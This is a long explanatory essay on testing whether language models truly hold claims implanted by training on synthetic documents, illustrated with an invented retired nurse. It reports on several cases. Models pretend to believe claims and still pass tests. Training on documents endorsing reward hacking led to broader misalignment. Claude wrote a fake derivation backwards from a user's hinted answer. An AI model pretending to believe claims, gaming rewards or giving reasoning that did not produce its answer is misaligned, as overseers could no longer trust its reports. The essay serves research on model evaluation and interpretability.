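Slocum and colleagues implanted a false law of gravity in a model, under which the force weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. Doubling the distance would then reduce the force to an eighth, rather than a quarter. The trained model used the false law to solve physics problems, and the law even affected its estimates of the chance of finding planets around other stars. But when the researchers asked it to criticise a text that stated the law, it identified the law as false.

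The request may have helped, because in the paper's Kansas example of this test, the model is told that the text came from another model with false beliefs and is asked what is wrong. A model that half accepted both laws would reasonably pick the less plausible one as the error. To check this, a tester could make the same request about a text that states the correct law and count how often the model rejects that law.

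Even so, a person who believed the false law would not normally apply it in one conversation and reject it in the next. On Schwitzgebel's dispositional account, there may be no yes-or-no answer to whether the model believes the law.

The law also conflicts with much of what the model has learned. With an inverse cube force, a planet's circular orbit would be unstable, and a slight disturbance could send the Earth spiralling into the Sun or away from it. A tester could ask whether the Earth's orbit would be stable. A model that can calculate with the cube but answers that nothing else would change has learned the formula but few of its consequences. But the correct answer depends on the documents, because a universe context can include a mechanism that keeps the planets in place. Marta's retirement is a better subject for a first experiment, since it contradicts nothing the model has learned.

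### Belief, pretence and later training

A model that only pretends to believe a claim can pass many of these tests. The Alignment Forum post *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* examines four measures from earlier work on synthetic documents, including multiple-choice and open questions. Llama 3.3 70B scored 100% on all four when prompted to pretend to believe a false claim about honey.

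Slocum and colleagues found two ways to tell pretence apart from the effect of synthetic documents. The pretending model did badly when told to scrutinise its own reasoning. In situations where acting on the false claim would cause real harm, it also used the claim much less often than the model trained on documents, for subtle errors and events before the end of the training data. But *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that checking for a belief after this kind of training is essentially the same problem as checking for one in any other model. Even though the tester knows what she taught the model, she still has to find out what it learned.

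*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes models that gave the right answers but did not later behave as expected. The models were trained on documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as acceptable, and they then described it favourably. If they had fully taken in the idea, learning to hack rewards should not have taught them that they were badly behaved. Yet when further training rewarded hacking, they became misaligned in other ways too. Telling models during that training that the hacking was acceptable prevented this. Jose and Stastny conclude that synthetic documents steer later learning predictably when they add a new association, but do not easily override an old one. A claim about an invented nurse requires only new associations.

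### When the documents contain the answer

A more basic problem with the generality tests is that the documents may have stated the consequences. Slocum and colleagues say that their universe contexts include potential implications of each claim, and a model wrote the documents to reinforce those contexts. If the model under test reads that bakeries need stricter safety rules because they bake at 450°F, its later advice about bakery safety could be recall of an inference made by the model that wrote the document.

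In one of their examples, the false claim was that financial traders unconsciously prefer prices that match ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. The universe context also described high-frequency trading firms building this effect into their algorithms, and an invented Swiss hedge fund improving its predictions by 23% by doing so. In one test, the model had to improve a high-frequency trading algorithm, and it proposed building in the effect. It could have got this idea from the context without inferring anything.

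Another test asked for the yearly tuition revenue of graduate programmes that combine psychology and finance, a subject the context does not mention. The trained model cited the invented hedge fund and estimated $66 million. The prompted model also mentioned the Fibonacci effect but estimated $23 million, close to the $23.4 million from the directly edited model, which ignored the effect. A judge looking for signs of the claim could therefore credit the prompted model with using it, although the claim seems not to have changed the estimate. Each figure comes from a single answer, so the trained model's higher estimate might be due to the claim or to chance. A tester should ask for each estimate many times and compare the results with and without the implanted claim.

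Slocum and colleagues also changed how varied the documents were while keeping their number at 40,000. Greater variety had little effect on direct questions about the claim but greatly improved the scores for generality. They conclude that varied documents force a model to connect the claim with the rest of its knowledge. But varied documents probably also state more consequences, so recall could explain the same result. Counting how many test answers appeared in each set of documents would help decide between the two explanations.

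A newer method provides some evidence that the models did not need to read the consequences. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, placing the relevant fact before each document. They then put a new false fact in the prompt. No training document was about this fact, so the model had to work out its consequences. For most classes of fact, it used the new fact in causal questions and rough estimates nearly as often as models trained on thousands of documents about that fact. On simple questions, the share of answers that treated the fact as the model's own knowledge rose from 9% before training to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000.

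If a fairly small model can derive such consequences from a fact in its prompt, models trained on synthetic documents may well have derived them too. This evidence is indirect, because combining facts from memory is harder than combining them in a prompt. The new method was also weaker under challenge. To settle the question, a tester has to keep the consequences out of the training documents.

### Designing the retirement experiment

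The tester decides which consequences to withhold before anyone writes a document. She can't withhold all of them. Almost any natural article about a retirement mentions the person's years of work, so the documents will give away that Marta worked at the hospital. It is easier to keep out the practical consequences:

| Topic | In the documents? | Purpose in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Marta retired from the city hospital in March 2025 | Yes, in many wordings, with her name sometimes first and sometimes last | To check that the training worked |
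| Her years on the ward and her farewell lunch | Yes | To make the documents natural |
| Her pension from April 2025 | Yes | To compare stated and withheld consequences |
| The April rota, the on-call list, her door pass and her vacant post | No | To test derivation |

The documents can include a newsletter item, a local newspaper interview, a colleague's speech and minutes of a meeting. An AI model that writes them will tend to add consequences unprompted. Telling it to avoid the word "rota" is not enough, because a sentence like "Tuesday nights won't be the same without her" also reveals the answer. To find such sentences, the tester can delete every statement that Marta retired and give the rest to another model with the question about the rota. If that model answers better with the remaining text than without it, the tester should rewrite or discard the document.

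General texts about retirement can stay in the training data. The model needs to know about retirement, because the test is whether it applies that knowledge to Marta.

She also needs a control model, because training can change a model's answers in ways unrelated to the claim. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* describes an experiment with control models trained on neutral text, truthful conversations or maths problems. The experiment also includes negated versions of the test statements, which would help identify a model that has only become more inclined to agree. For the Marta example, a closer control is a copy of the same model trained on the same documents, except that Marta moves to another ward of the hospital in March instead of retiring. Her name, the farewell lunch and the style stay the same, but she still needs shifts in April.

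A third copy trains on documents that also state the withheld consequences. Comparing it with the main model shows how much a leak would have raised the score.

The tester might invent 20 nurses to get reliable percentages. Slocum and colleagues usually needed between 2,000 and 10,000 documents before a model accepted a claim. Generating 40,000 documents with Claude 3.5 Haiku cost them about $80. At that rate, 10,000 documents about each of the 20 nurses would cost about $400 per model, not counting training.

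### Reading an invented result

Suppose the tester asks each model ten versions of every question about each nurse, without written reasoning, and gets these invented results:

| Answer | Control: moved to another ward | Retired, consequences withheld | Retired, consequences stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the nurse retired in March 2025 | 2% | 97% | 98% |
| Leaves her off the April 2025 rota | 5% | 71% | 96% |
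| Would cancel her door pass in April 2025 | 8% | 66% | 95% |
| Gives her shifts on the February 2025 rota | 94% | 91% | 63% |

The main model left the nurses off the April rota 66 percentage points more often than the control. Since no document mentioned rotas, this is strong evidence that the model usually derived the answer from the claim. The ten answers about each nurse may not be independent. If they always agreed, the 71% figure would be based on only 20 observations, with a margin of error of about 20 points, but the difference from the control would still be far too large to be due to chance.

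The third model looks better on the April rota, but stating the consequences in the documents seems to have taught it to link the nurses' names with having no shifts. It often left them off the February rota too, when they were still working. Without the February question, this model would have ranked first.

Suppose instead that the main model reports the nurses' retirement 97% of the time but leaves them off the April rota only 7% of the time. It has learned the sentence without this consequence, but the tester should find out why before she concludes that it doesn't understand retirement. If it gets the rota right 95% of the time when she puts the retirement notice in the prompt, it can draw the inference but does not do so from memory. She can also remove the notice and let the model reason in writing. If it writes that Marta retired and then leaves her off, it has turned a remembered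 fact into text that it can use. A manager could then rely on it for the rota, as long as she leaves its reasoning on.

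## Looking for the inference inside the model

A model that reads about Marta Olsen's retirement and leaves her off the April rota may have inferred that she is no longer available, or it may have reached the same rota in some other way. A large enough lookup table, like the machine Block imagined, could print that rota without inferring anything. Internal evidence can indicate whether the model represents the intermediate step, here that Marta no longer works at the hospital, and whether the rota depends on that step. A model could represent the step and still leave Marta off for another reason, such as having already filled every shift.

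Models process text in a series of layers. At each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers, called an activation, which later layers use. Anyone with the model's parameters can record and change these numbers while the model is running. Outsiders can do this with open models but usually not with commercial ones, so the most detailed evidence about Claude comes from its developer, Anthropic.

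### Training a probe to detect truth

An internal probe is a small classifier that receives an activation but never sees the text. To train one to detect truth, researchers collect statements that they know to be true or false and run each one through the model. They usually record the activation near the end of the sentence, because information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. The simplest probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

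p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

In this formula, h is the activation, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b to bring p close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. For example, if an activation had only two numbers, 2 and 1, with weights of 1.5 and −1, and b were −0.5, the total would be (1.5 × 2) + (−1 × 1) − 0.5 = 1.5, and p would be about 0.82. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the probe measures how far along that direction an activation lies.

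In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained slightly more complex probes on 6,084 statements about six subjects, such as "The hyena has a freshwater habitat", which is false. They tested each probe on a subject that was not in its training, and the probes did fairly well. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the experiment with Meta's model LLaMA 30B and added negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true. The table gives the range of accuracy over the three layers they tried:

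| Test | Science facts | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statements | 81% to 83% | 72% to 77% |
| Negated statements, after training on plain statements about other subjects | 37% to 41% | 43% to 56% |
| Negated statements, after training on all the plain statements and on negated statements about the other subject | 53% to 60% | 57% to 63% |

Guessing would score about 50%. A probe that classified 81% of the plain science facts correctly and ignored the word "not" would classify only 19% of their negations correctly. The actual score of about 40% suggests that negation affected the probe's output, but often not enough to reverse it. A probe like this could rate both "Marta works at the hospital" and "Marta doesn't work at the hospital" as true.

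Collin Burns and colleagues had tried to avoid labels altogether. They took pairs of statements that contradict each other and trained a probe to give them probabilities that add up to 1, without telling it which statement was true. If p⁺ is the probability for the plain statement and p⁻ the probability for its negation, training minimises

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second stops the probe from meeting that requirement by outputting 0.5 every time.

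When Levinstein and Herrmann tried this on simple sentences, the probes achieved a very low loss but an accuracy of only 50% to 57%. Accuracy can't fall below 50%, because a probe that is usually wrong becomes usually right when its answers are reversed. Most of the probes had learned to detect negation. In the last layer, they gave plain statements an average output of 0.97 and negated ones an average of 0.04, although only about half of the plain statements were true. A statement and its negation with exactly these values would have a loss of about 0.002. Burns and colleagues' adjustment to the activations, meant to hide the grammatical difference, didn't stop the probes from detecting it.

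### Properties that accompany truth

Negation is only one way a probe can go wrong. Levinstein and Herrmann list other properties that would fit the training labels nearly as well as truth, such as being commonly believed, or being both true and written in the style of Wikipedia. They compare this to a classifier trained to tell cows from camels using photographs in which the cows stand on grass and the camels on sand. The classifier learns to rely on the background, so it labels a cow on a beach as a camel.

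More varied statements can rule out some of these properties but not all. Researchers can only label statements whose truth is settled, and most of those are also commonly believed and easy to look up. Requiring consistency doesn't help much either, because the probability that a statement is "true and commonly believed" and the probability that it is "false or not commonly believed" also add up to 1.

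A tester who trains a probe to detect retirement would have the same problem. If every retirement notice in her training set mentions a pension and no transfer notice does, the probe may detect pensions instead. She could test it on one notice in which a nurse changes wards and receives a letter about her future pension, and another in which a nurse retires but money isn't mentioned.

Control tasks check for a different fault, memorisation. The tester gives the notices random labels and trains the same kind of probe on them. Because these labels are unrelated to the content, a probe that learns them has enough capacity to memorise individual notices, which makes its success with the real labels less impressive. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, attributes this warning to Hewitt and Liang (2019). But a probe that detects pensions rather than retirement would pass this control, because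 random labels are unrelated to either. To catch it, the tester also needs a simple classifier trained only on the words of each notice. If that classifier does nearly as well as the probe, the probe's score is weak evidence that the model represents anything beyond the words.

Researchers responded to the failures with negation by looking for directions that also work for negated and combined sentences. Later results, such as the nearly coherent degrees of belief in the 2026 study of belief stability, are more encouraging, but they are not direct repeats of the 2023 tests. They also don't rule out that a probe is detecting what the model treats as commonly said. Slocum and colleagues' probe also missed weaknesses that their challenges revealed.

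### Four requirements for a belief-like representation

The same two philosophers, with their names in the other order, later asked what a researcher should look for instead. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree. The table applies them to the retirement claim:

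| Criterion | What it requires | A check for the retirement claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The beliefs that the probe reports are mostly true on subjects where the model should know the answer | After the model has read 100 staff notices, the probe gives high values for people who retired and low values for the others |
| Coherence | They obey the rules of logic and probability, survive rewording and extend to combined sentences | The values for "Marta retired" and "Marta did not retire" add up to about 1, and "Marta left her post" is at least as probable as "Marta retired" |
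| Uniformity | The same representation, read in the same way, works for every subject | A probe trained on statements about cities and numbers also works for statements about Marta |
| Use | The representation guides what the model does | Changing it changes the April rota |

The argument for accuracy is that beliefs should help explain why a model is so successful, and false beliefs would rarely do that. A tester needs to adapt the criterion if she has trained a model on documents about invented nurses, since there are no facts about them. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that for models trained on specially made data, it may be better to ask whether a belief is reasonable given that data. In the retirement experiment, the tester should compare the model's beliefs with what the documents stated.

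Uniformity is harder to justify as a condition for understanding this particular claim. A model might represent who works where and use that to plan rotas without having any general way of marking sentences as true. It would fail the uniformity criterion but still draw the inference about April. Uniformity makes more sense for Herrmann and Levinstein's purpose of finding a representation that helps people interpret a model and predict its behavior on many subjects.

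An ordinary probe cannot check the criterion of use. Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate this with an investor whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. The investor reverses the uncle's predictions to get accurate forecasts, which depend entirely on what the uncle tells him. But the uncle doesn't believe those forecasts, because he buys shares according to his own predictions. A probe might likewise extract accurate information about Marta from numbers that the model doesn't use when it writes the rota. To find out whether the model uses them, a researcher has to change the numbers and see whether the rota changes.

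### Replacing Texas with California

A deliberate change of this kind is called an intervention. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used interventions to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, completed the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could have inferred that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or stored a direct link between Dallas and Austin. The question about locker 212 has the same structure, with Marta in place of Texas.

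The researchers worked in five steps:

1. They built a more readable approximation of the model. A single artificial neuron often does several unrelated jobs, so they trained a replacement with 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognisable concept.
2. They identified the features that were active on the Dallas sentence, labelled them by looking at other texts that activated them, and put related ones into groups. One group stood for Texas, for example, and another for being about to name a capital.
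3. They traced how the groups affected one another. This suggested that Dallas activated Texas, and that Texas and "capital" together led to "Austin".
4. They returned to the original model and suppressed one group at a time. With Dallas suppressed, the Texas features became weaker and the model named other state capitals. With the group for naming a capital suppressed, it gave answers that were not capitals.
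5. They ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the features for California. Then they went back to the Dallas sentence, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento".

The sentence still mentioned Dallas in the last step, so if the model had relied only on a stored link from Dallas to Austin, activating California should not have produced Sacramento. The researchers finalized their labels and groups before measuring the effects, so they could not adjust them to fit the results.

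Lindsey and colleagues also found that the model's Dallas features supported "Austin" directly, without going through Texas, so a shortcut and a two-step inference both contributed to the answer. Similarly, if a real nurse's retirement was in the news, a model might have stored an old rota without her and also be able to work out that she should not be on a new one.

The researchers estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these successes. Even then, they explained only a small part of what the model was doing. The approximation is imperfect, and it copies the model's attention patterns without explaining them. These patterns determine how information moves between tokens. The missing explanation matters for a rota of forty names, because the model has to connect each name with the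 right notice, and it probably does so largely through attention.

### Testing many intermediate steps

The swap with California could have worked because the California features already partly represented "Sacramento", in which case the researchers would have inserted the answer themselves. A later Anthropic paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), reports comparable interventions on a larger scale and checks for this problem.

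The researchers looked for directions in a model's activations that correspond to words it could say. For each layer ℓ, they calculated

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

J_ℓ measures how a small change in the activation at token t affects the final layer at the same token or a later one (t′), averaged over tokens and over 1,000 texts. Averaging removes effects specific to one text. Combining J_ℓ with the model's last step, which converts activations into words, gives one direction for each word in the model's vocabulary. The researchers call the part of the activations built from a few of these directions the J-space.

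In one test, a model had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The direction for "spider" was active in the middle layers, although neither the prompt nor the answer contained the word. When the researchers swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations and left everything else unchanged, the answer changed from 8 to 6.

They repeated this with 50 two-step questions, replacing the intermediate concept with a random one of the same kind. The answer that fitted the new concept became the model's top choice in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. To check whether the swaps worked only by inserting the new answer, they also swapped the answers directly, replacing 8 with 6. If swapping in "ant" had worked only because it also added some "6", both kinds of swap should have taken effect at the same depth in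 the model. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier, which is strong evidence that the model used that concept to work out the answer.

Another experiment comes closer to testing inferential role because it follows one concept into several inferences. The researchers replaced "France" with "China" in the same way each time and asked for the country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave China's. Over 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap produced the appropriate answer 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words, and most failures involved concepts only weakly active before the swap. So the method can trace a shared representation through several inferences, but it often fails even for simple facts.

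The same paper gives an example of information that is present but not used in a particular task. A model read a Spanish passage, and "Spanish" was active in the J-space whatever the researchers asked it to do. When they swapped "Spanish" for "French" there and asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When they made the same swap and asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. The results were similar across eight passages. A probe for "Spanish" would have succeeded in both tasks, although only the author question depended on what it detected.

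Ordinary probes can also pick up a lot of activity that has little effect on the answer. The researchers built probes for intermediate concepts without using the J-space, then split each probe into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part typically accounted for only 10% to 15% of the variation in the probe, but swapping it changed the answer as intended on 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the much larger outside part worked on 28%, and on only 6% when the researchers kept the swap from affecting the concept's representation in the J-space.

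### A direction for reasoning and recall

It would save a tester a great deal of work if one measurement could tell her whether a model was reasoning or recalling. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, claim to have found something like this in four families of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They collected questions that seemed to need reasoning, such as maths problems, and questions that seemed to need memory, such as who wrote a book. For a large set of exam questions, GPT-4o decided which were which by scoring each from 0 to 1. The researchers then subtracted one average activation from the other:

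r = (average activation on reasoning questions) − (average activation on memory questions)

Activations for the two kinds of question lay on opposite sides along r in both English and Chinese. In Llama 3 8B, an exam question's position along r also had a correlation of 0.84 with GPT-4o's score. Programming tasks, which plausibly need both memory and reasoning, fell near the middle.

They also added a multiple of r to the activations. Pushing the models towards the reasoning side raised their scores by 0.9 to 15.5 percentage points on the exam questions that needed reasoning, and by 0.8 to 4.1 points on school maths problems. Pushing them the other way improved most of the scores on memory questions. It also hurt performance on GSM-Symbolic, which gives the maths problems new names and numbers, more than on the original problems, as we would expect if the models had memorised some of the originals.

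These results are good evidence that the direction affects performance, but weaker evidence that it separates reasoning from recall, because the labels describe the questions and not how the model answered them. As Nwadike and colleagues pointed out, the same maths problem can require reasoning from one model and recall from another, depending on their training data. Hong and colleagues found some reasoning questions on the memory side and suspect that the models had seen them before. But a model could also recall the answer to a question on the reasoning side.

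Nabi, an independent researcher, tested how far the separation depends on the wording of the questions. In August 2026, he reported results for a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on 200 maths problems and 200 factual questions of similar length. A single direction separated the two sets with 99.75% accuracy. With random labels, accuracy fell to 49%, so the probe had not simply memorised its examples. But a classifier given only the words that occurred in each question was right 96% of the time, so most of the separation could come from the difference in vocabulary between maths problems and trivia questions.

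Nabi then compared the model with a public version that had been through reinforcement learning on maths problems. A direction still separated the two groups almost perfectly, but it was not the same direction. The average cosine between the old and new directions was 0.45, which corresponds to an angle of about 63 degrees. Nabi made no interventions, so his results do not contradict Hong and colleagues' finding that moving activations along their direction changes scores, but they are evidence against reusing a direction after further training. A tester who trains a model on documents about Marta's retirement should therefore retrain the probes afterwards.

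Even a reliable direction of this kind would be of limited use for the retirement claim. It might indicate that the model was in a state suited to reasoning when it planned the rota, but not that it was reasoning from Marta's retirement.

### What a tester could conclude about Marta

A successful probe doesn't by itself show that the model uses the information the probe detects. Suppose a probe for retirement passes the controls and gives a high value for Marta while the model is writing the April rota. Information about her retirement is then available at that point, but the model may have given her no shifts for some other reason.

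To test that, she could replace the model's representation of retiring with its representation of moving to another ward, as the researchers replaced Texas with California. A nurse who has only changed wards still needs shifts in the hospital. If the model now puts Marta on the hospital's April rota, and an equally large random change to the activations has no such effect, its original answer depended on the representation of her retirement. The evidence is stronger if the same swap also makes the model keep her door pass active but doesn't change its answers about the February rota or the other nurses' shifts. If none of these answers was in the training data, this would be good evidence that the model derived them.

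Even then, the conclusion covers only the prompts and consequences she tested. The model might also have a shortcut to the same answer, as it did for Austin. The swap would work equally well if the model were only playing along with a story in which Marta had retired, so it would not show whether the model believed the claim.

Failing to find a representation justifies a much weaker conclusion. In another experiment from the July 2026 paper, a model broke the lines of a text at about the right length, which required tracking the number of characters, but the researchers did not find that number in the J-space. When they asked the model how long a line was, the number appeared there. The model had evidently been using the information in a form their method did not detect. Anthropic notes that the J-space isn't involved in most of what the model does, including recalling simple facts. Leaving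 a retired nurse off a rota may be so routine that it does not involve the J-space either.

When a swap leaves the hospital's April rota unchanged, the result is more informative if the tester knows that the swap took effect. With the same change in place, she can ask the model what happened to Marta in March. If it answers that Marta moved to another ward but still leaves her off the rota, the rota probably doesn't depend on the representation the tester changed. If it still answers that Marta retired, the swap probably didn't take effect, and the tester can learn nothing from the unchanged rota.

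## Reaching a verdict from mixed results

Different kinds of test rarely all give the same result for one model. Suppose a model defines "retire" correctly and leaves Marta Olsen, a retired nurse, off the April rota, but does badly on the same questions about a retired bus driver. An average score would hide the difference between the nurse and the driver, which is the best clue to what went wrong. The table gives the most likely interpretation of some common patterns of results, along with a further check that might overturn it.

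| Pattern of results | Likeliest reading | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| Defines "retire" well but misclassifies plain cases that people get right | It has stored the definition and can only partly apply it | Ask for the answers in another format |
| Defines well, applies badly, and does worse still with invented names | It relies on recall for both the definition and the familiar cases | Give people the version with invented names |
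| Handles new names but keeps Marta off the rota after her return | It has learned a fixed link between "retired" and "no shifts" | Ask whether she has come back, in case it missed the sentence |
| Right with the notice in the prompt, wrong when it learned the fact in training | It can draw the inference but does not do so reliably from memory | Let it reason in writing first |
| Does well on published questions and badly on new ones of the same kind | The published questions were in its training data | Find out whether people think the new ones are harder |
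| Fails in one answer format and passes in another | It has the connection, and the format caused the failures | Make sure the easier format contains no hints |
| Gives the same right answers with and without the notice | The retirement claim did not affect its answers | Ask questions that nobody could answer without the notice |
| Passes the question sets, but changing its representation of retiring leaves the rota unchanged | None yet | Ask the altered model what happened to Marta |

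These readings assume the tests were fair. A model can also fail because of something the tester did not mean to test, or pass without having the ability.

### Failures with another cause

A student who knows her subject may fail an exam because she is nervous. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) argues that AI researchers often suspect that a model passed a test without having the ability being tested, but seldom ask whether a model that failed might have had it.

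Mixed results may come from an extra demand in the task. Millière and Rathkopf describe work by Hu and Frank on whether models are sensitive to the difference between "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". Comparing the probabilities that a model gave to the two sentences often produced better results than showing it both and asking which was better English. Judging grammar explicitly is a separate skill from following it. Similarly, *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that a base model, which has only been trained to predict text, may be unable to answer a question about false beliefs in the required format but still give the right completion a higher probability.

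The retirement questions could cause the same trouble if a scoring program accepts only the words "can't tell" and rejects "The notice doesn't give her age", which is just as good an answer. Unclear instructions can also produce failures. If a manager attaches an old staff list and asks for a rota that includes everyone on it, a model might give Marta shifts because it took the instruction literally.

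A model can also answer wrongly because it has done too little computation. Geiping and colleagues built an experimental model that can repeat its internal steps before it answers. In one test sentence, someone put glow sticks in jars to make lamps, but had to get larger jars because something was too big. The model had to fill in what was too big. It rated "jars" as more probable after a few steps, but "glow sticks" as more probable after more steps. Testing it with only a few steps would have made it look unable to solve the problem.

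Memorised answers can also interfere with a general method. In the experiment with modular addition, the model had already formed one while memorised answers were still lowering its score on new problems. Similarly, a model with an old hospital rota in its training data might assign Marta her usual Tuesday night shift, even if it can work out what retirement implies.

An ingenious defender could excuse any failure in one of these ways. Millière and Rathkopf accept a task demand as an excuse only if it lowers performance and is separate from the ability being tested. The second condition can be hard to judge. For example, models solved puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?", but did worse when Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet. Webb and colleagues replied that a shuffled alphabet requires counting positions, which models do poorly, so the failures were not evidence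 about analogical reasoning. But keeping track of positions is arguably part of solving this analogy. A tester should decide what belongs to the ability before seeing the results. She can then remove the suspected obstacle without giving away the answer, and drop the excuse if the score doesn't rise.

### Comparing models with people

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, asks how to tell whether a difference in behaviour reflects a difference in underlying ability. According to *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision*, his answer is that a fair comparison gives machines the limits people have, gives people the limits machines have, and adapts the task to each. For example, if nurses have to plan the rota from memory after reading the notices once, the model should not have the notices in its prompt. If the model gets one attempt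 and can't ask questions, the nurses shouldn't phone a colleague. The nurses could fill in a chart while the model writes a table, as long as both have the same information.

Unequal test conditions can reverse the result of a comparison between people and models. Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat language models at matching verbs to their subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, whereas the models had received only the sentences. When he put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than those given to people.

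People need to take the same test because they also miss consequences of their own beliefs. A nurse who went to Marta's retirement lunch may still put Marta on the summer holiday list, and nobody would conclude that the nurse doesn't know what retiring is. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for scoring nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of human competence. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes one form of it, in which testers ignore people's slips but expect near-perfect scores from models. For a fair baseline, *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* recommends giving people the same items, choosing people who are new to the task, and asking them how hard it was.

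Even when the scores are equal, the tester should compare the kinds of mistake as well as the number. If nurses and a model both make three mistakes in a hundred rotas, the nurses may have overlooked names at the end of a long list, while the model drops anyone whose spouse has retired.

An evaluator should not mark a model down for reaching right answers by an unfamiliar method. Millière and Rathkopf call this mistake mechanistic chauvinism. Their example is a model that adds numbers with a general algorithm different from ours. The model can still add, because its algorithm works for new sums. Evidence about what happens inside a model can help establish how general its method is, but the method need not resemble human thinking.

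### Successes with another cause

The best-known way for a model to pass a test unfairly is for the test to have leaked into its training data. Entity replacement and unpublished questions protect against this, but they don't remove hints from the wording. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways in which tests of moral judgement point to the answer. Test writers leave out background details, so whatever remains in the story must matter. They also choose loaded verbs such as "steal" or "save", and end with a question that makes it obvious that a judgement is needed.

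A question about Marta can help in the same way. "Marta has retired. Should the April rota give her shifts?" puts the fact next to the decision that depends on it. A planner would more often find the notice among unrelated messages and have to realise that it affects the rota. To test whether a model makes this connection by itself, a tester should bury the notice among such messages, leave Marta and retirement out of the request, and check that the model still handles the rest of the rota.

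Lenient grading is another cause. Testers often use a language model to grade written answers because people are slow and expensive. Let a be the true share of right answers, s the share of right answers that the grader accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The reported score is

reported score = s·a + f·(1 − a)

Suppose a grader accepts every right answer and 30% of wrong ones. A model that is right 60% of the time will score 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 72%, and one that is right 80% of the time will score 86%. The grader inflates both scores and shrinks the gap between them from 20 points to 14. If people mark a sample of the answers, the tester can estimate how often the grader accepts right and wrong answers, then use those rates to calculate a model's true accuracy from its score. She needs separate estimates for each model because the grader may be more lenient towards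 some styles of writing than others.

Human graders also have biases. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar doubts that people's preferences between two answers deserve much weight, because length and style often influence them. For the retirement claim, a tester can avoid most grading problems by checking the finished rota for Marta's name.

### Reasoning written before the answer

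Many current models write out reasoning before they answer, and their scores often depend on it. Suppose such a model writes that Marta retired in March, that the rota is for April, and that she is therefore unavailable. If those steps led to its answer, the model derived the answer, even though it did so in writing. Millière and Rathkopf cite theoretical work by Merrill and Sabharwal on why writing out steps helps. A standard language model can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces a token, which is too little for many problems with several dependent steps. Each token it writes allows further computation.

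A tester should therefore report results with and without written reasoning. A hospital might not mind if a model gets the rota right only when it reasons in writing. This would matter more to someone who wants to know whether the belief has its usual connections. If a person had to write three lines before realising that a retired colleague was unavailable, they would seem to have an odd grasp of the fact that the colleague had retired.

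The harder problem is that the written steps may not be the ones that produced the answer. Lindsey and colleagues found examples of this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, in the same 2025 study where they replaced Texas with California. When the model added 36 and 59, one internal route estimated the rough size of the total while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, it described the school method of carrying the one. In another case, they gave the model a calculation involving the cosine of a large number, which it could not work out, along with an answer that a user claimed to have found by hand. The model wrote down a value for the cosine that led to the user's answer, and the researchers' tracing indicated that it had worked backwards from that answer to get the value.

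The model described its addition inaccurately, but it deserves credit for working out the total, because the method it used works for other numbers. It doesn't deserve that credit for the cosine, because it took the answer from the prompt and wrote steps that only looked like a derivation. So an inaccurate explanation is not a reason to reject a right answer, nor does a sensible one rule out recall or guessing from a hint.

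The tester can change one of the written steps to find out whether they affect the answer. She lets the model write that Marta retired, replaces this with "Marta moved to another ward of the hospital in March", and has the model continue. If Marta now appears on the rota, the written step influences the answer. If Marta doesn't appear, the rota may already have been determined before the model wrote anything, or the model may have detected that the new sentence contradicts the notice. The text it writes next may help distinguish these explanations, though that text could be unreliable too.

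### Combining the tests

Suppose a tester thinks at first that a model is as likely as not to be competent with the retirement claim, meaning that it meets the target she has set. She then gives it a test that 90% of competent systems and 30% of incompetent ones pass (all the figures here are invented). By Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds × P(result | competent) / P(result | incompetent)

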